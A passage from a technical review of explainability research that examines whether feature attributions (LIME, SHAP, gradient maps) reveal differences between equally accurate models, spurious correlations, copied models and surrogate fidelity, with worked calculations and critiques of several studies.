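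LIME produced almost no disagreement between models. For wine, it gave all 27 models the same top feature on nearly every input, while SHAP found differences in 12% of comparisons. Perhaps the models did rely on the same feature, or perhaps LIME's simple approximation hid real differences. The paper favours one explanation in its results and the other in its discussion. LIME's rankings matched the models' sensitivities slightly better than SHAP's (average rank correlations of 0.71 for LIME and 0.63 for SHAP on houses, and 0.31 and 0.29 on wine), which is weak evidence against the idea that LIME was just hiding differences. Either way, an auditor comparing two of these wine models could reach a different conclusion depending on the method.

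### Reporting only what good models agree on

If equally good models give different explanations, a cautious analyst could report only the parts they share. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this for the order of the features. Its method ranks one feature above another only if that feature matters more in every model in the Rashomon set, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. The result is a partial order, in which loan length might rank above credit history while account balance can't be compared with either.

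For a linear model with squared error, the whole Rashomon set can be worked out exactly. Take two features with average 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $r$, and let the best model have weights $w^*_1$ and $w^*_2$. For someone who is one standard deviation above average on both, the SHAP values (with the correlation broken) are simply the weights. Across all models whose mean squared error is within $\epsilon$ of the best, the difference between the two SHAP values covers the range

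$$(w^*_1-w^*_2)\pm\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{1-r}}$$

Suppose the best weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and a model counts as good if its error is at most 0.01 above the minimum. If the features are uncorrelated, the difference between their scores lies between 0.26 and 0.54, so the first feature scores higher in every good model. If their correlation is 0.9, the difference ranges from −0.05 to 0.85, and the second feature scores higher in some good models. The sum of the two scores, however, stays between 0.70 and 0.90. The good models differ mainly in how they divide this total between the features, because the data contain few cases in which one feature is high and the other low.

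The results also depend on the margin $\epsilon$. Reducing it to 0.005 in the correlated case narrows the range to between 0.08 and 0.72, and the first feature again ranks higher in every model. A larger margin helps the analyst avoid statements that depend on a lucky choice of model, but it leaves fewer statements to make, and with enough good models there may be none left to give a refused applicant.

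Exact calculations like this one aren't available for most neural networks, so a consensus among the models someone has trained could fail as soon as they train another. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng look for a small set of good models whose attributions differ from each other. This should expose a false consensus sooner than random retraining would.

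A looser alternative is the reliability score in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, which averages the rank correlations between all pairs of models for a single case. When four of the study's models had an average above 0.7, the chance that the fifth agreed with them was 89.2%, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. The study derived and tested these thresholds on the same datasets. Four of the five models were also tree-based, so a high score can reflect little more than agreement among those four.

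Consensus among models is useful to someone studying the data, because a pattern found in every good model is less likely to be an accident of one model. It is less useful to an applicant refused by one particular model, because if that model relies on an unusual feature that the others don't use, the consensus will leave that feature out.

A consensus can also come from the explanation method. If LIME's approximation smoothed out the differences between the wine models, the agreement on their top feature would be an artefact, and adding more models wouldn't reveal it. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, because two good models may really use different features, as models A and B did, or the method may be turning trivial differences into different rankings. These surveys show that explanations often disagree even among models that nobody manipulated, so similar predictions are a poor reason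 to expect similar explanations. To tell whether the models or the method are responsible in a given case, a researcher needs models whose differences are known in advance.

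## Experiments with models known to differ

An experimenter can train models to rely on different features, check their predictions to confirm that they do, and then test whether the explanations reflect this difference.

If two models' attributions differ before their behaviour does, the attributions could serve as a warning. Finding both differences after the models' behaviour has diverged is weaker evidence that the two are linked, because separately trained models differ in many ways that may be unrelated.

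### A hospital tag on an X-ray

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. They asked whether explanations would help her find out.

The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They trained some networks on ordinary images and others on images in which one class always carried a spurious signal (a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background). In the hand X-rays, the affected class was pre-puberty.

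A network might ignore the added signal, so Adebayo and colleagues checked each one with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal $c$ and that the network didn't assign to the affected class $j$. They then added the signal and measured how often the network switched to $j$:

$$\text{SC}=P\big[\hat y(x+c)=j\ \big|\ \hat y(x)\neq j\big]$$

A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The two kinds of network therefore behave very differently when the signal appears.

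### Three measures of detection

Let $E_{\text{spu}}$ and $E_{\text{norm}}$ be the explanations of a spurious and a normal network, $x$ a clean image, $x^+$ the same image with the signal added, and $m$ a map that highlights only the signal. With SSIM as the similarity $S$, the study's three measures are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{K-SSD}&=S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x^+),\,m\big)\\ \text{CCM}&=S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x),\,E_{\text{norm}}(x)\big)\\ \text{FAM}&=S\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x^+),\,E_{\text{spu}}(x^+)\big)\end{aligned}$$

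The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) is high when a spurious network's explanation of an image containing the signal highlights that signal. The false alarm measure (FAM) is high when a normal network's explanation of such an image looks like a spurious network's, which could lead a user to suspect that the normal network relies on the signal.

The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) represents the engineer's position if none of her images has a tag. A high CCM means that the two networks have similar explanations on clean images even though they will behave differently once the tag appears, so she would get no warning from the explanations.

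In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch the researchers had added to the training images, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the cause from a misclassified image, because it can highlight only what is in the image and the patch was missing.

The scores for the bone-age networks were as follows:

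| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that scale, all four methods pointed to the tag reasonably well when it was present, and they report similar results for the stripes. Guided Backpropagation did this best, but it also had by far the highest CCM, so its maps of clean images were the least useful for telling the networks apart.

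The other three methods had CCM scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which the guide classes as weak similarity. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag, although scores this low could mean that the explanations did differ. We can't tell from the scores alone, because the study doesn't report how similar two normal networks' explanations are to each other. If two normal networks also score 0.37, the maps contain no sign of the tag that SSIM can detect, but if they score 0.8, the sign is clear. Even then, the engineer has only one network and no normal one to compare it with.

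The FAM scores are more worrying. On tagged images from other classes, the two kinds of network usually give different answers, but for these three methods their maps were more alike on tagged images than on clean ones. A tag stands out from an X-ray, so a normal network's map may highlight it even if the tag doesn't change the network's answer. In the dog-breed task, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the tag-only map slightly better (0.76) than the maps of networks that relied on the tag (0.71). SSIM probably inflates both figures because the tag-only map is mostly blank, but a user who trusted them would suspect the wrong network.

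Blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. A heat map can show that the background matters, but not that it matters because it is blurry, much as LIME couldn't show that a sepia tint made a photograph "retro". The size of the failure is uncertain because another table in the paper reports similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

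### Two hundred participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group knew the classifier might rely on spurious signals, and the blinded group did not.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and a control group saw only predictions. Others saw TCAV scores, which measure how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user chooses, such as the tag. The rest saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The median ratings were:

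| Explanation | Normal, blinded | Spurious, blinded | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led the blinded participants to reject the spurious classifiers, and only TCAV led the warned participants to reject them. TCAV requires someone to choose the spurious signal as a concept to test, so it helps people who already suspect that signal.

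The result for SmoothGrad is a little better than the study's conclusion suggests. In both groups, SmoothGrad users gave spurious classifiers a median rating one point below normal ones, while the control group rated them no lower. The maps may have made people more doubtful about the spurious classifiers, though not enough to reject them. A one-point change in a median on a five-point scale is weak evidence either way.

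### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that CCM is very hard to interpret. No CCM value indicates that an explanation contains no information, and different kinds of explanation need different similarity measures, so their scores aren't comparable. They proposed training a separate classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS), and guessing would score 0.5.

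The idea comes from information theory. Let $P_s$ and $P_n$ be the distributions of explanations from spurious and normal networks. The classifier's average loss, in bits, is

$$\ell=1-D_{JS}(P_s,P_n)+\varepsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of loss because $\varepsilon$ is rarely small enough to ignore. A high EDS therefore shows that explanations contain information about the spurious signal, but a low one could just mean that the classifier failed to find that information.

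A classifier trained on only two networks could learn to recognise those particular networks. To prevent this, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each signal, all from different initial weights. They trained the classifier on 70 of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each, using new images. The networks classified simple shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise across the whole image.

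Before testing real explanations, Cardozo and colleagues made artificial heat maps for a task with a planted stripe. The "ideal" maps highlighted the shape for normal networks and the stripe, or the place where it would have been, for spurious ones. For clean images from the unaffected class, however, both kinds of network got the same map. Other maps had noise added, and the last set was pure noise. The real maps came from Integrated Gradients.

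| Heat maps | CCM | EDS, all images | EDS, clean images from unaffected classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, ideal | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.492 |
| Artificial, noisy | 0.993 | 0.702 | 0.459 |
| Artificial, pure noise | 0.996 | 0.512 | 0.510 |
| dSprites, square | 0.877 | 0.799 | 0.590 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.689 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.877 | 0.717 | 0.610 |
| 3dshapes, square | 0.828 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
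| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.810 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.846 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

CCM barely distinguished ideal maps from pure noise, while EDS put the ideal maps well above chance and the noise at chance. The real maps also scored well above chance on EDS, at about 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites and almost 1 on 3dshapes. So the maps contained information about the spurious signal, even where a CCM above 0.8 suggested the two kinds of network had similar explanations.

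The CCM of 0.996 for pure noise is strange. Unrelated noise should have an SSIM near zero, and Adebayo and colleagues measured less than 0.00023 for two random images. The constants in the SSIM formula are a likely cause. The usual settings for images with pixel values up to 255 make $c_2$ about 58.5. If two unrelated noise maps have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this constant dominates the formula and the SSIM is about 0.997. If that is what happened, the 0.996 reflects a badly scaled SSIM and is little help in interpreting the much lower CCM scores in the X-ray study. The objection that CCM lacks a baseline still applies to both studies.

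### What the classifier could and couldn't predict

In EDS, the classifier uses an explanation of a clean image to predict whether an unseen network will respond to a signal that isn't in the image. In this setting, differences in attributions revealed a difference in behaviour before it appeared.

But training the classifier took 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the same signal it was later tested on. An engineer who has only one network and doesn't suspect the tag couldn't train such a classifier. Cardozo and colleagues describe the classifier as having "sufficient prior knowledge", so the paper's subtitle, which calls the spurious correlations "unknown", is somewhat overstated.

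It is also unclear which features of the maps the classifier used. Because Integrated Gradients is complete, the classifier could have estimated the network's confidence by summing the scores in a map, unless the researchers had rescaled the maps. A spurious network may well be less confident about a clean image from the affected class, because its usual clue is missing. The engineer could see this lower confidence in the output without any explanation. Comparing the classifier with a second one trained only on the outputs would show how much the maps add.

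Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the information is often invisible to people, but they didn't test this with human participants. They base the conclusion on maps of clean 3dshapes images from unaffected classes, which show no obvious sign of a spurious signal even though the classifier identified the kind of network at least 98% of the time. The ratings from Adebayo and colleagues' participants are consistent with this conclusion, but those participants saw different maps of different images.

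### When the signal is still in the data

The engineer's images may not be as clean as CCM assumes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, which is why models that exploit them look accurate. This also means that the spurious signal can be found in the test images. SpRAy, for instance, computes attribution maps for many images and groups similar maps together, so a person can look for a group that makes no sense without guessing the signal beforehand.

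*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in audio data, and the classifiers learned four of them. The researchers looked for concepts that recurred across many explanations and clearly identified three of the four. For the fourth, the sound of wind, the method found only "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms for models that hadn't learned a shortcut. Five correlations make a small test, but the result suggests that the engineer would do better to look for patterns across many explanations than to inspect them one at a time.

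### Taxi policies that behave identically

In the experiments so far, the researchers planted a difference and checked whether the explanations showed it. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, instead started from models that behaved identically. They trained 100 neural networks, or policies, each from a different random seed, to drive a simulated taxi by copying an optimal driver's decisions. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel.

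Passengers and destinations appear at random, so two policies could get different results by luck. The researchers therefore used a model checker, a program that examines every state a policy can reach and calculates the probability of every outcome. They found that 82 policies behaved identically and always completed all five jobs.

The researchers then used gradients to rank ten input features, such as fuel and the taxi's position, for each policy. Of the 82 policies, 21 had the same ranking as at least one other, and the other 61 each had a unique ranking. Gross and colleagues count any difference in ranking as an internal difference, which is a very lenient criterion. The rank correlation is at least 0.85 for every pair among the 21 published rankings, so these explanations would agree by the standards of most studies.

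The rankings also cover every state in the training data, including states the policies never reach. Two policies could act differently in those states and still count as identical, so a difference in their rankings might reflect different decisions, not just different reasons for the same decisions.

The researchers then took five policies with different rankings and increased the number of jobs. The table gives each policy's probability of completing all of them:

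| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

The policies behaved identically in one set of conditions and very differently in another. Gross and colleagues conclude that the policies' internal differences show up when conditions change. Some internal difference must be responsible, since the policies had the same task and training data, but the experiment doesn't show that the attributions captured it. Testing this would require comparing them with policies that shared a ranking, such as the three with identical rankings of all ten features. If those diverged as much with seven jobs, differences in ranking would not explain the divergence.

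The published figures allow a very small test of whether policies with similar rankings perform similarly, if the policy numbers refer to the same policies in both of the study's tables. In that case, policies 4 and 5 have almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99, but their chances of completing seven jobs are 18% and 94%. Policies 1 and 4 have less similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.87, but their chances are 0% and 18%. Two pairs are too few to support a general conclusion, but they give no reason to think that the rankings predicted the differences in performance. Gross and colleagues leave that question to future work.

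Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, compare models before and after one replaces another, and report correlations as high as 0.998 between the size of the change in attributions and the size of the change in outputs. They measured both changes on the same inputs, so this isn't a prediction either.

### Scoring explanations by their predictions

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) ask how explanations could help someone choose between models that perform equally well. They want explanations to differ when models reach the same predictions in different ways, and to stay the same when models differ only on inputs unlike the data.

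Many existing scores fail the first requirement. A common benchmark for linear models treats the model's weights as the correct explanation and checks whether an attribution has the right order and signs. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, describes three models with weights (0.7, 0.3), (0.99, 0.01) and (0.02, 0.01). An attribution that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first one higher gets a perfect score for all three, although the second feature has almost no effect on the second model's output.

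Their alternative, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output. For each data point $x_i$, it takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the $k$ nearest other points on those features alone. It then uses the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for $x_i$. The score is the share of correct guesses:

$$\text{AXE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i=m(x_i)\big]$$

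Here $m(x_i)$ is the model's prediction and $\hat y_i$ is the guess. Suppose the data form four clusters at the corners of a square and the model outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive. If an explanation names $x_1$, a point's neighbours all share its prediction, and the score is about 1. If it names $x_2$, half the neighbours have a different prediction, and the score is about 0.5.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on a type of disguised classifier built earlier by Slack and colleagues. It decides real cases by race or gender, but LIME and SHAP explanations don't reveal this. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand. The correct ones ranked race or gender first, and the misleading ones ranked an irrelevant "foil" feature first. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten comparisons, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00 against 0.68 to 0.77 for the foils. Two rival measures,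 which alter features and track the change in output, were also tested. One failed in three of the ten comparisons and the other in seven. Both measures run the model on the kind of unusual input that the disguise exploits.

The disguise doesn't affect AXE, because AXE uses only the model's predictions on the data. For the same reason, it can't distinguish two models that make the same predictions there. In the earlier two-point example, an explanation that names $x_1$ gets a perfect score for both model A and model B, and so does one that names $x_2$. AXE therefore fails the researchers' first requirement when the predictions are identical.

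Rawal and colleagues write that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, but more precisely, it determines whether those attributes predict the model's decisions. This test didn't separate the two because no other feature predicted the decisions as well. If a lender's model used some other feature that matched gender perfectly, AXE would give the highest score to an explanation that named gender. That might be enough for an investigator who cares about unequal outcomes, but it doesn't identify the feature the model uses.

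The experiment compared several explanations of the same model, not one method's explanations of different models. So, despite the paper's title, it didn't test whether explanations can be used to tell models apart. It also didn't test behaviour under new conditions, which AXE is designed to exclude.

### Comparing models with human expectations

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, compare a model's heat maps with the part of each image that a person would use. This avoids the engineer's problem of having no normal network for comparison. One of their measures divides the area that the highlighted region $S_i$ shares with the human region $H_i$ by the total area that the two cover, and averages over all images:

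$$\text{EA}_{\text{IoU}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|H_i\cap S_i|}{|H_i\cup S_i|}$$

The other is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the human region.

They first added a coloured square to the corner of each MNIST image. They trained one network on images in which the colour matched the digit, and another on images with random colours. On test images with matching colours, the networks' accuracy was 99.6% and 98.1%, respectively. But the top pixel lay on the digit in only 4.8% of the first network's maps, compared with 69.9% of the second's. When the colours were random, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1%. Its maps of the matching-colour images had already shown signs of this problem, even though its accuracy on them was high. However, those images contained the spurious signal, unlike the clean X-rays in the CCM comparison.

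The researchers then trained networks to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. In one training set, black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling. The network trained on this biased set was 93.6% accurate on test images with a similar pattern but only 66.2% accurate when hair colour and smiling were unrelated. The pixel with the highest attribution was never on the mouth for this network, but it was there in 26.3% of images for an unbiased network. Again, the maps of the original test images gave some sign of the later drop in accuracy.

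A third experiment shows how easily this hint could mislead. Bang and colleagues trained three more networks on the unbiased photographs, and all three were 92% to 93% accurate. The top pixel was on the mouth in 84% of images for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which mostly highlighted the nose. Judged by how often the top pixel was on the mouth, the third network looks as bad as the biased one, although it learned from unbiased data. The difference could also be smaller than it looks, because the maps came from Grad-CAM. For this kind of network, Grad-CAM usually starts from a grid of about 7 by 7 cells, so the mouth and nose may fall in neighbouring cells.

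Bang and colleagues suggest that someone who expects people to wear face masks should choose a network that doesn't rely on the mouth. This implies that such a network would perform better on masked faces, which they could easily have tested by covering the mouths in the photographs, but didn't.

The researchers tested a broader prediction, that a network that focuses on the right object might have learned something that carries over to new tasks. For each of 195 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, they measured how well the network's attribution maps matched boxes that people had drawn around the objects. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal features, using one example of each class in CIFAR-100. They found no correlation between a network's alignment with the boxes and its performance on the new task.

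Bang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 may be too easy a test, since its small pictures usually contain only one object, so a network doesn't need to find it among others. The new task also required a new final classifier, but the heat maps had explained the old one's decisions. Differences between designs could also have hidden a relationship, because gradient maps of transformers tend to be blocky and match the boxes less well for that reason alone.

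## Explanation similarity as a measure of distance between models

Some tools rely on the assumption that models with similar explanations are alike. A company might use such a tool to find out whether a competitor has copied its model. A bank might use another to check that the explanations of a simple, readable model match those of the complicated model it stands in for. Other methods train one model to imitate another's explanations, in the hope that it will also behave like the other model.

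### Zest

The most direct ways to measure the distance between two neural networks are to compare their weights or their predictions. Comparing weights works only if the networks have the same architecture. Predictions can be compared for any pair, but the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. *A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing LIME explanations instead.

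Their method, Zest, runs LIME on a set of reference images, switching patches of each image off to get one weight per patch. It joins the weights from all the images into one long list for each model, then takes the cosine distance between the two lists:

$$d(f,g)=1-\cos(w_f,w_g)$$

*Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) describes Zest's default settings, which use 128 reference images and 1,000 altered copies of each, or 128,000 queries per model.

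Jia and colleagues used Zest to detect stolen models, including copies trained on the original's answers. They also used it to check machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples from a model, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their data. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) later gave the same training job to several cloud providers and used distances such as Zest to spot those that had tampered with it.

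A raw distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Zest Model Distance*, the notes that accompany the code, recommends training at least five pairs of unrelated models and dividing the raw distance by the average distance between those pairs. This provides the baseline that the cause-for-concern measure lacked in the X-ray study. But the notes then treat any ratio below 1 as evidence that two models are related, which is far too lenient. If the distances between unrelated pairs are spread evenly around their average, half of those pairs will have a ratio below 1. Accusing someone of theft requires a cut-off that unrelated pairs rarely fall below, and five pairs are too few to find it.

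### What LIME weights keep and lose

For one reference image, let $f$ be the list of a model's outputs on the $n$ altered copies. Let $Z$ be the table that records which patches are on in each copy, with an extra column of ones for the intercept, and let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of weights for closeness to the original. If LIME has no cap on the number of features and no other penalty, its coefficients are

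$$w=(Z^{\top}WZ)^{-1}Z^{\top}Wf$$

Everything to the left of $f$ depends on the altered copies and not on the model. If we call it $A$, then for two models tested on the same copies

$$w_f-w_g=A(f-g)$$

Equal outputs give equal LIME weights, and nearly equal outputs give nearly equal weights. Zest can work because a stolen model that still behaves like the original on the altered images must have similar weights, whatever its design. Both models have to be given the same altered images, because otherwise even a model compared with itself could get a distance above zero.

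The converse fails. With 1,000 copies, 50 patches and an intercept, the formula compresses 1,000 outputs into 51 numbers, so the outputs can vary in 949 independent directions without changing the weights. An image with only two patches is enough to show the problem:

| Patches switched on | Output of model F | Output of model G |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| First only | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second only | 0.4 | 0.2 |
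| Both | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If all four copies count equally, LIME fits the same formula to both models, 0.2 plus 0.2 for each patch that is on, so the Zest distance between them is zero. But adding one patch to the blank image raises F's output by 0.2 and lowers G's by the same amount. LIME misses this difference because it averages away the interaction between the patches. The cosine also ignores the overall size of the weights, so two models count as identical if one's weights are exactly double the other's.

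Zest therefore summarizes how a model behaves on many altered images, and it can't contain more information than the outputs used to compute it. It could still measure the distance between models better than those outputs do. If unrelated models differ mainly in which patches matter, and a copy differs from its original mainly in small irregularities, the linear fit would remove most of the irregularities and keep the differences between unrelated models.

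There is some evidence that Zest distance is related to behaviour on other inputs. Severi and colleagues tested how often adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause mistakes, transferred between 13 image classifiers. Transfer was less frequent between classifiers with a greater Zest distance, with an average correlation of −0.59. The correlation varied a lot with the target, from −0.87 for one classifier to about zero for another. Severi and colleagues didn't check whether a distance between raw outputs would have predicted transfer just as well.

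### Zest against simpler tests

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for detecting stolen models. One test runs the original model and the suspect on randomly chosen inputs and compares their answers. Another, introduced in the paper, uses only inputs that the original gets wrong and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. The table gives the share of stolen models that each test caught with 100 queries while wrongly flagging at most 5% of unrelated models.

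| How the thief made the copy | Zest | Random inputs | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the model unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowered its numerical precision | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Trained it further | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adapted it to another dataset | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Removed some of its weights | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Trained a new model on its probabilities | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
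| Trained a new model on its labels | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Did the same, then hardened the copy against adversarial examples | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Zest did at least as well as random inputs in every row, even with far fewer queries than it normally uses, but this doesn't establish that the LIME weights helped. Zest runs the models on altered images instead of ordinary ones, and LIME uses class scores, whereas random sampling in Godinot and colleagues' analysis compares only labels. Either difference could explain the advantage. A cleaner test would give both models the same altered images and compare their class scores directly, without fitting a regression. Godinot and colleagues built about 100 new methods by recombining parts of existing ones, so they could have run this test, but the gains they discuss come from changing the queries.

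The shared-mistakes test equalled or beat Zest in every row, and a short calculation explains why mistakes are so useful. Suppose the original is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, the suspect is wrong on a share $e'$, and the two disagree on a share $\delta$. Wherever the original is right, a disagreement means that the suspect is wrong, so disagreements of this kind cover at most $e'$ of all inputs. The rest must fall among the original's mistakes. On one of those mistakes, the two models therefore disagree with probability at least

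$$\frac{\delta-e'}{e}$$

If the original model and a second model are both 95% accurate and disagree on 8% of inputs, a random input has an 8% chance of telling them apart, but an input the original gets wrong has at least a 60% chance. An exact copy agrees with the original on every input.

This weakens the case for Zest, which was attractive because it depends less on the choice of inputs than direct comparison does. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, also objects that most output-based tests need excellent test cases, which are hard to get. But a company that owns a model can find the model's mistakes just by running it on labelled data.

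### Comparing models with different kinds of output

The outputs of two networks are not directly comparable if one names objects and the other estimates distances, because there is no sensible way to subtract one output from the other. But the networks' gradients with respect to the input have the same shape, with one value for each entry in the image.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ModelGiF*, make use of this. Their method follows the gradient along a straight line from a blank image $x'$ to a reference image $x$ and keeps the running total:

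$$g(t)=\int_0^t \nabla f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

It then compares two models' curves by cosine distance at each point $t$ and adds up the results. Multiplying the final value $g(1)$ by $x-x'$ gives Integrated Gradients, but the full curve contains more information. If two models have identical curves, their outputs change by the same amount between the blank image and every point on the line, not just the end. For example, the functions $x$ and $3x-2x^2$ have the same Integrated Gradients score at $x=1$ but different curves, $t$ and $3t-2t^2$. Cosine distance misses this difference because, with only one feature, it compares only signs.

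Song and colleagues tested ModelGiF on 17 networks trained for different visual tasks, such as detecting edges, estimating depth and classifying images. They checked whether the distances between networks matched an existing record of how well learning one task helps with another. The rank correlation was 0.36 for Zest, 0.62 to 0.69 for three other comparisons of attribution maps, and 0.83 for ModelGiF. Comparing the networks' internal representations of the same images gave 0.78. Gradients can evidently capture something about what a network has learned, but most of the attribution methods did worse than comparing internal representations. ModelGiF also needs access to gradients, which a company investigating a competitor's online service usually won't have.

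### Has the model forgotten?

Song and colleagues also repeated Zest's unlearning experiment with ModelGiF. They trained a reference network on a full dataset and chose 128 of its training images to delete. They then measured its distance on those 128 images from three other networks:

| Network compared with the reference | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data from a different starting point | 0.74 | 0.77 |
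| Trained from scratch without the 128 images | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| The reference itself, adjusted to forget the 128 images | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The network that had never seen the images was further from the reference than the one that had, so the distance reflected a difference in training history. Measuring each network's confidence might be a simpler way to detect this difference, because networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on. The experiment doesn't compare the two approaches.

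Song and colleagues conclude from the last row that the adjusted network hadn't fully forgotten the deleted images. That may be true, but the adjusted network started out as the reference and would probably have stayed close to it anyway. The other two networks didn't start from the reference, and Apicella and colleagues' experiments showed how much explanations can vary with the starting weights. Measuring the same distances on images that nobody asked to delete could help separate the two possibilities. If the adjusted network is just as close to the reference there, its closeness on the deleted images is no evidence that it retains information about them.

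### Surrogates that agree for different reasons

People usually judge a surrogate by how often its predictions match those of the complicated model it copies. In *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023) object that a surrogate can match those predictions "with a completely different rationale". Their measure, ShapGAP, compares the surrogate's SHAP values with the original model's, and they tried it on healthcare and finance data.

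There is a strong case for checking a surrogate's reasons as well as its predictions, because its purpose is to explain the original model. If a bank's model rejects people for short credit histories and its surrogate rejects the same people for low incomes, the surrogate's explanation would mislead applicants who read it, even if the two models' predictions always matched.

A small gap in SHAP values does guarantee something about the scores. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between the two models' lists of SHAP values for an input with $n$ features. Because SHAP values add up to the output minus the average output,

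$$\Big|\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)-\big(E[f]-E[g]\big)\Big|=\Big|\sum_i\Delta\phi_i\Big|\le\sqrt{n}\,\lVert\Delta\phi\rVert$$

With 10 features and a gap of 0.01, the two models' scores can differ by at most about 0.03, apart from any difference in their averages. So when both models produce scores, a small gap implies a close match at the explained input. The measure also compares how the models divide their scores among the features. A small gap doesn't guarantee a close match at nearby inputs, as $x$ and $3x-2x^2$ showed.

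A large gap is harder to interpret. Models A and B from the two-point example would have a large gap or none, depending only on how SHAP handles the correlation between the features. A surrogate is also usually a different class of model from the original, and such pairs often have different SHAP rankings even when their predictions agree. The gap between the original and a retrained copy would be a useful baseline, because a surrogate is unlikely to match the original more closely than the copy does.

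### Teaching a student the teacher's reasons

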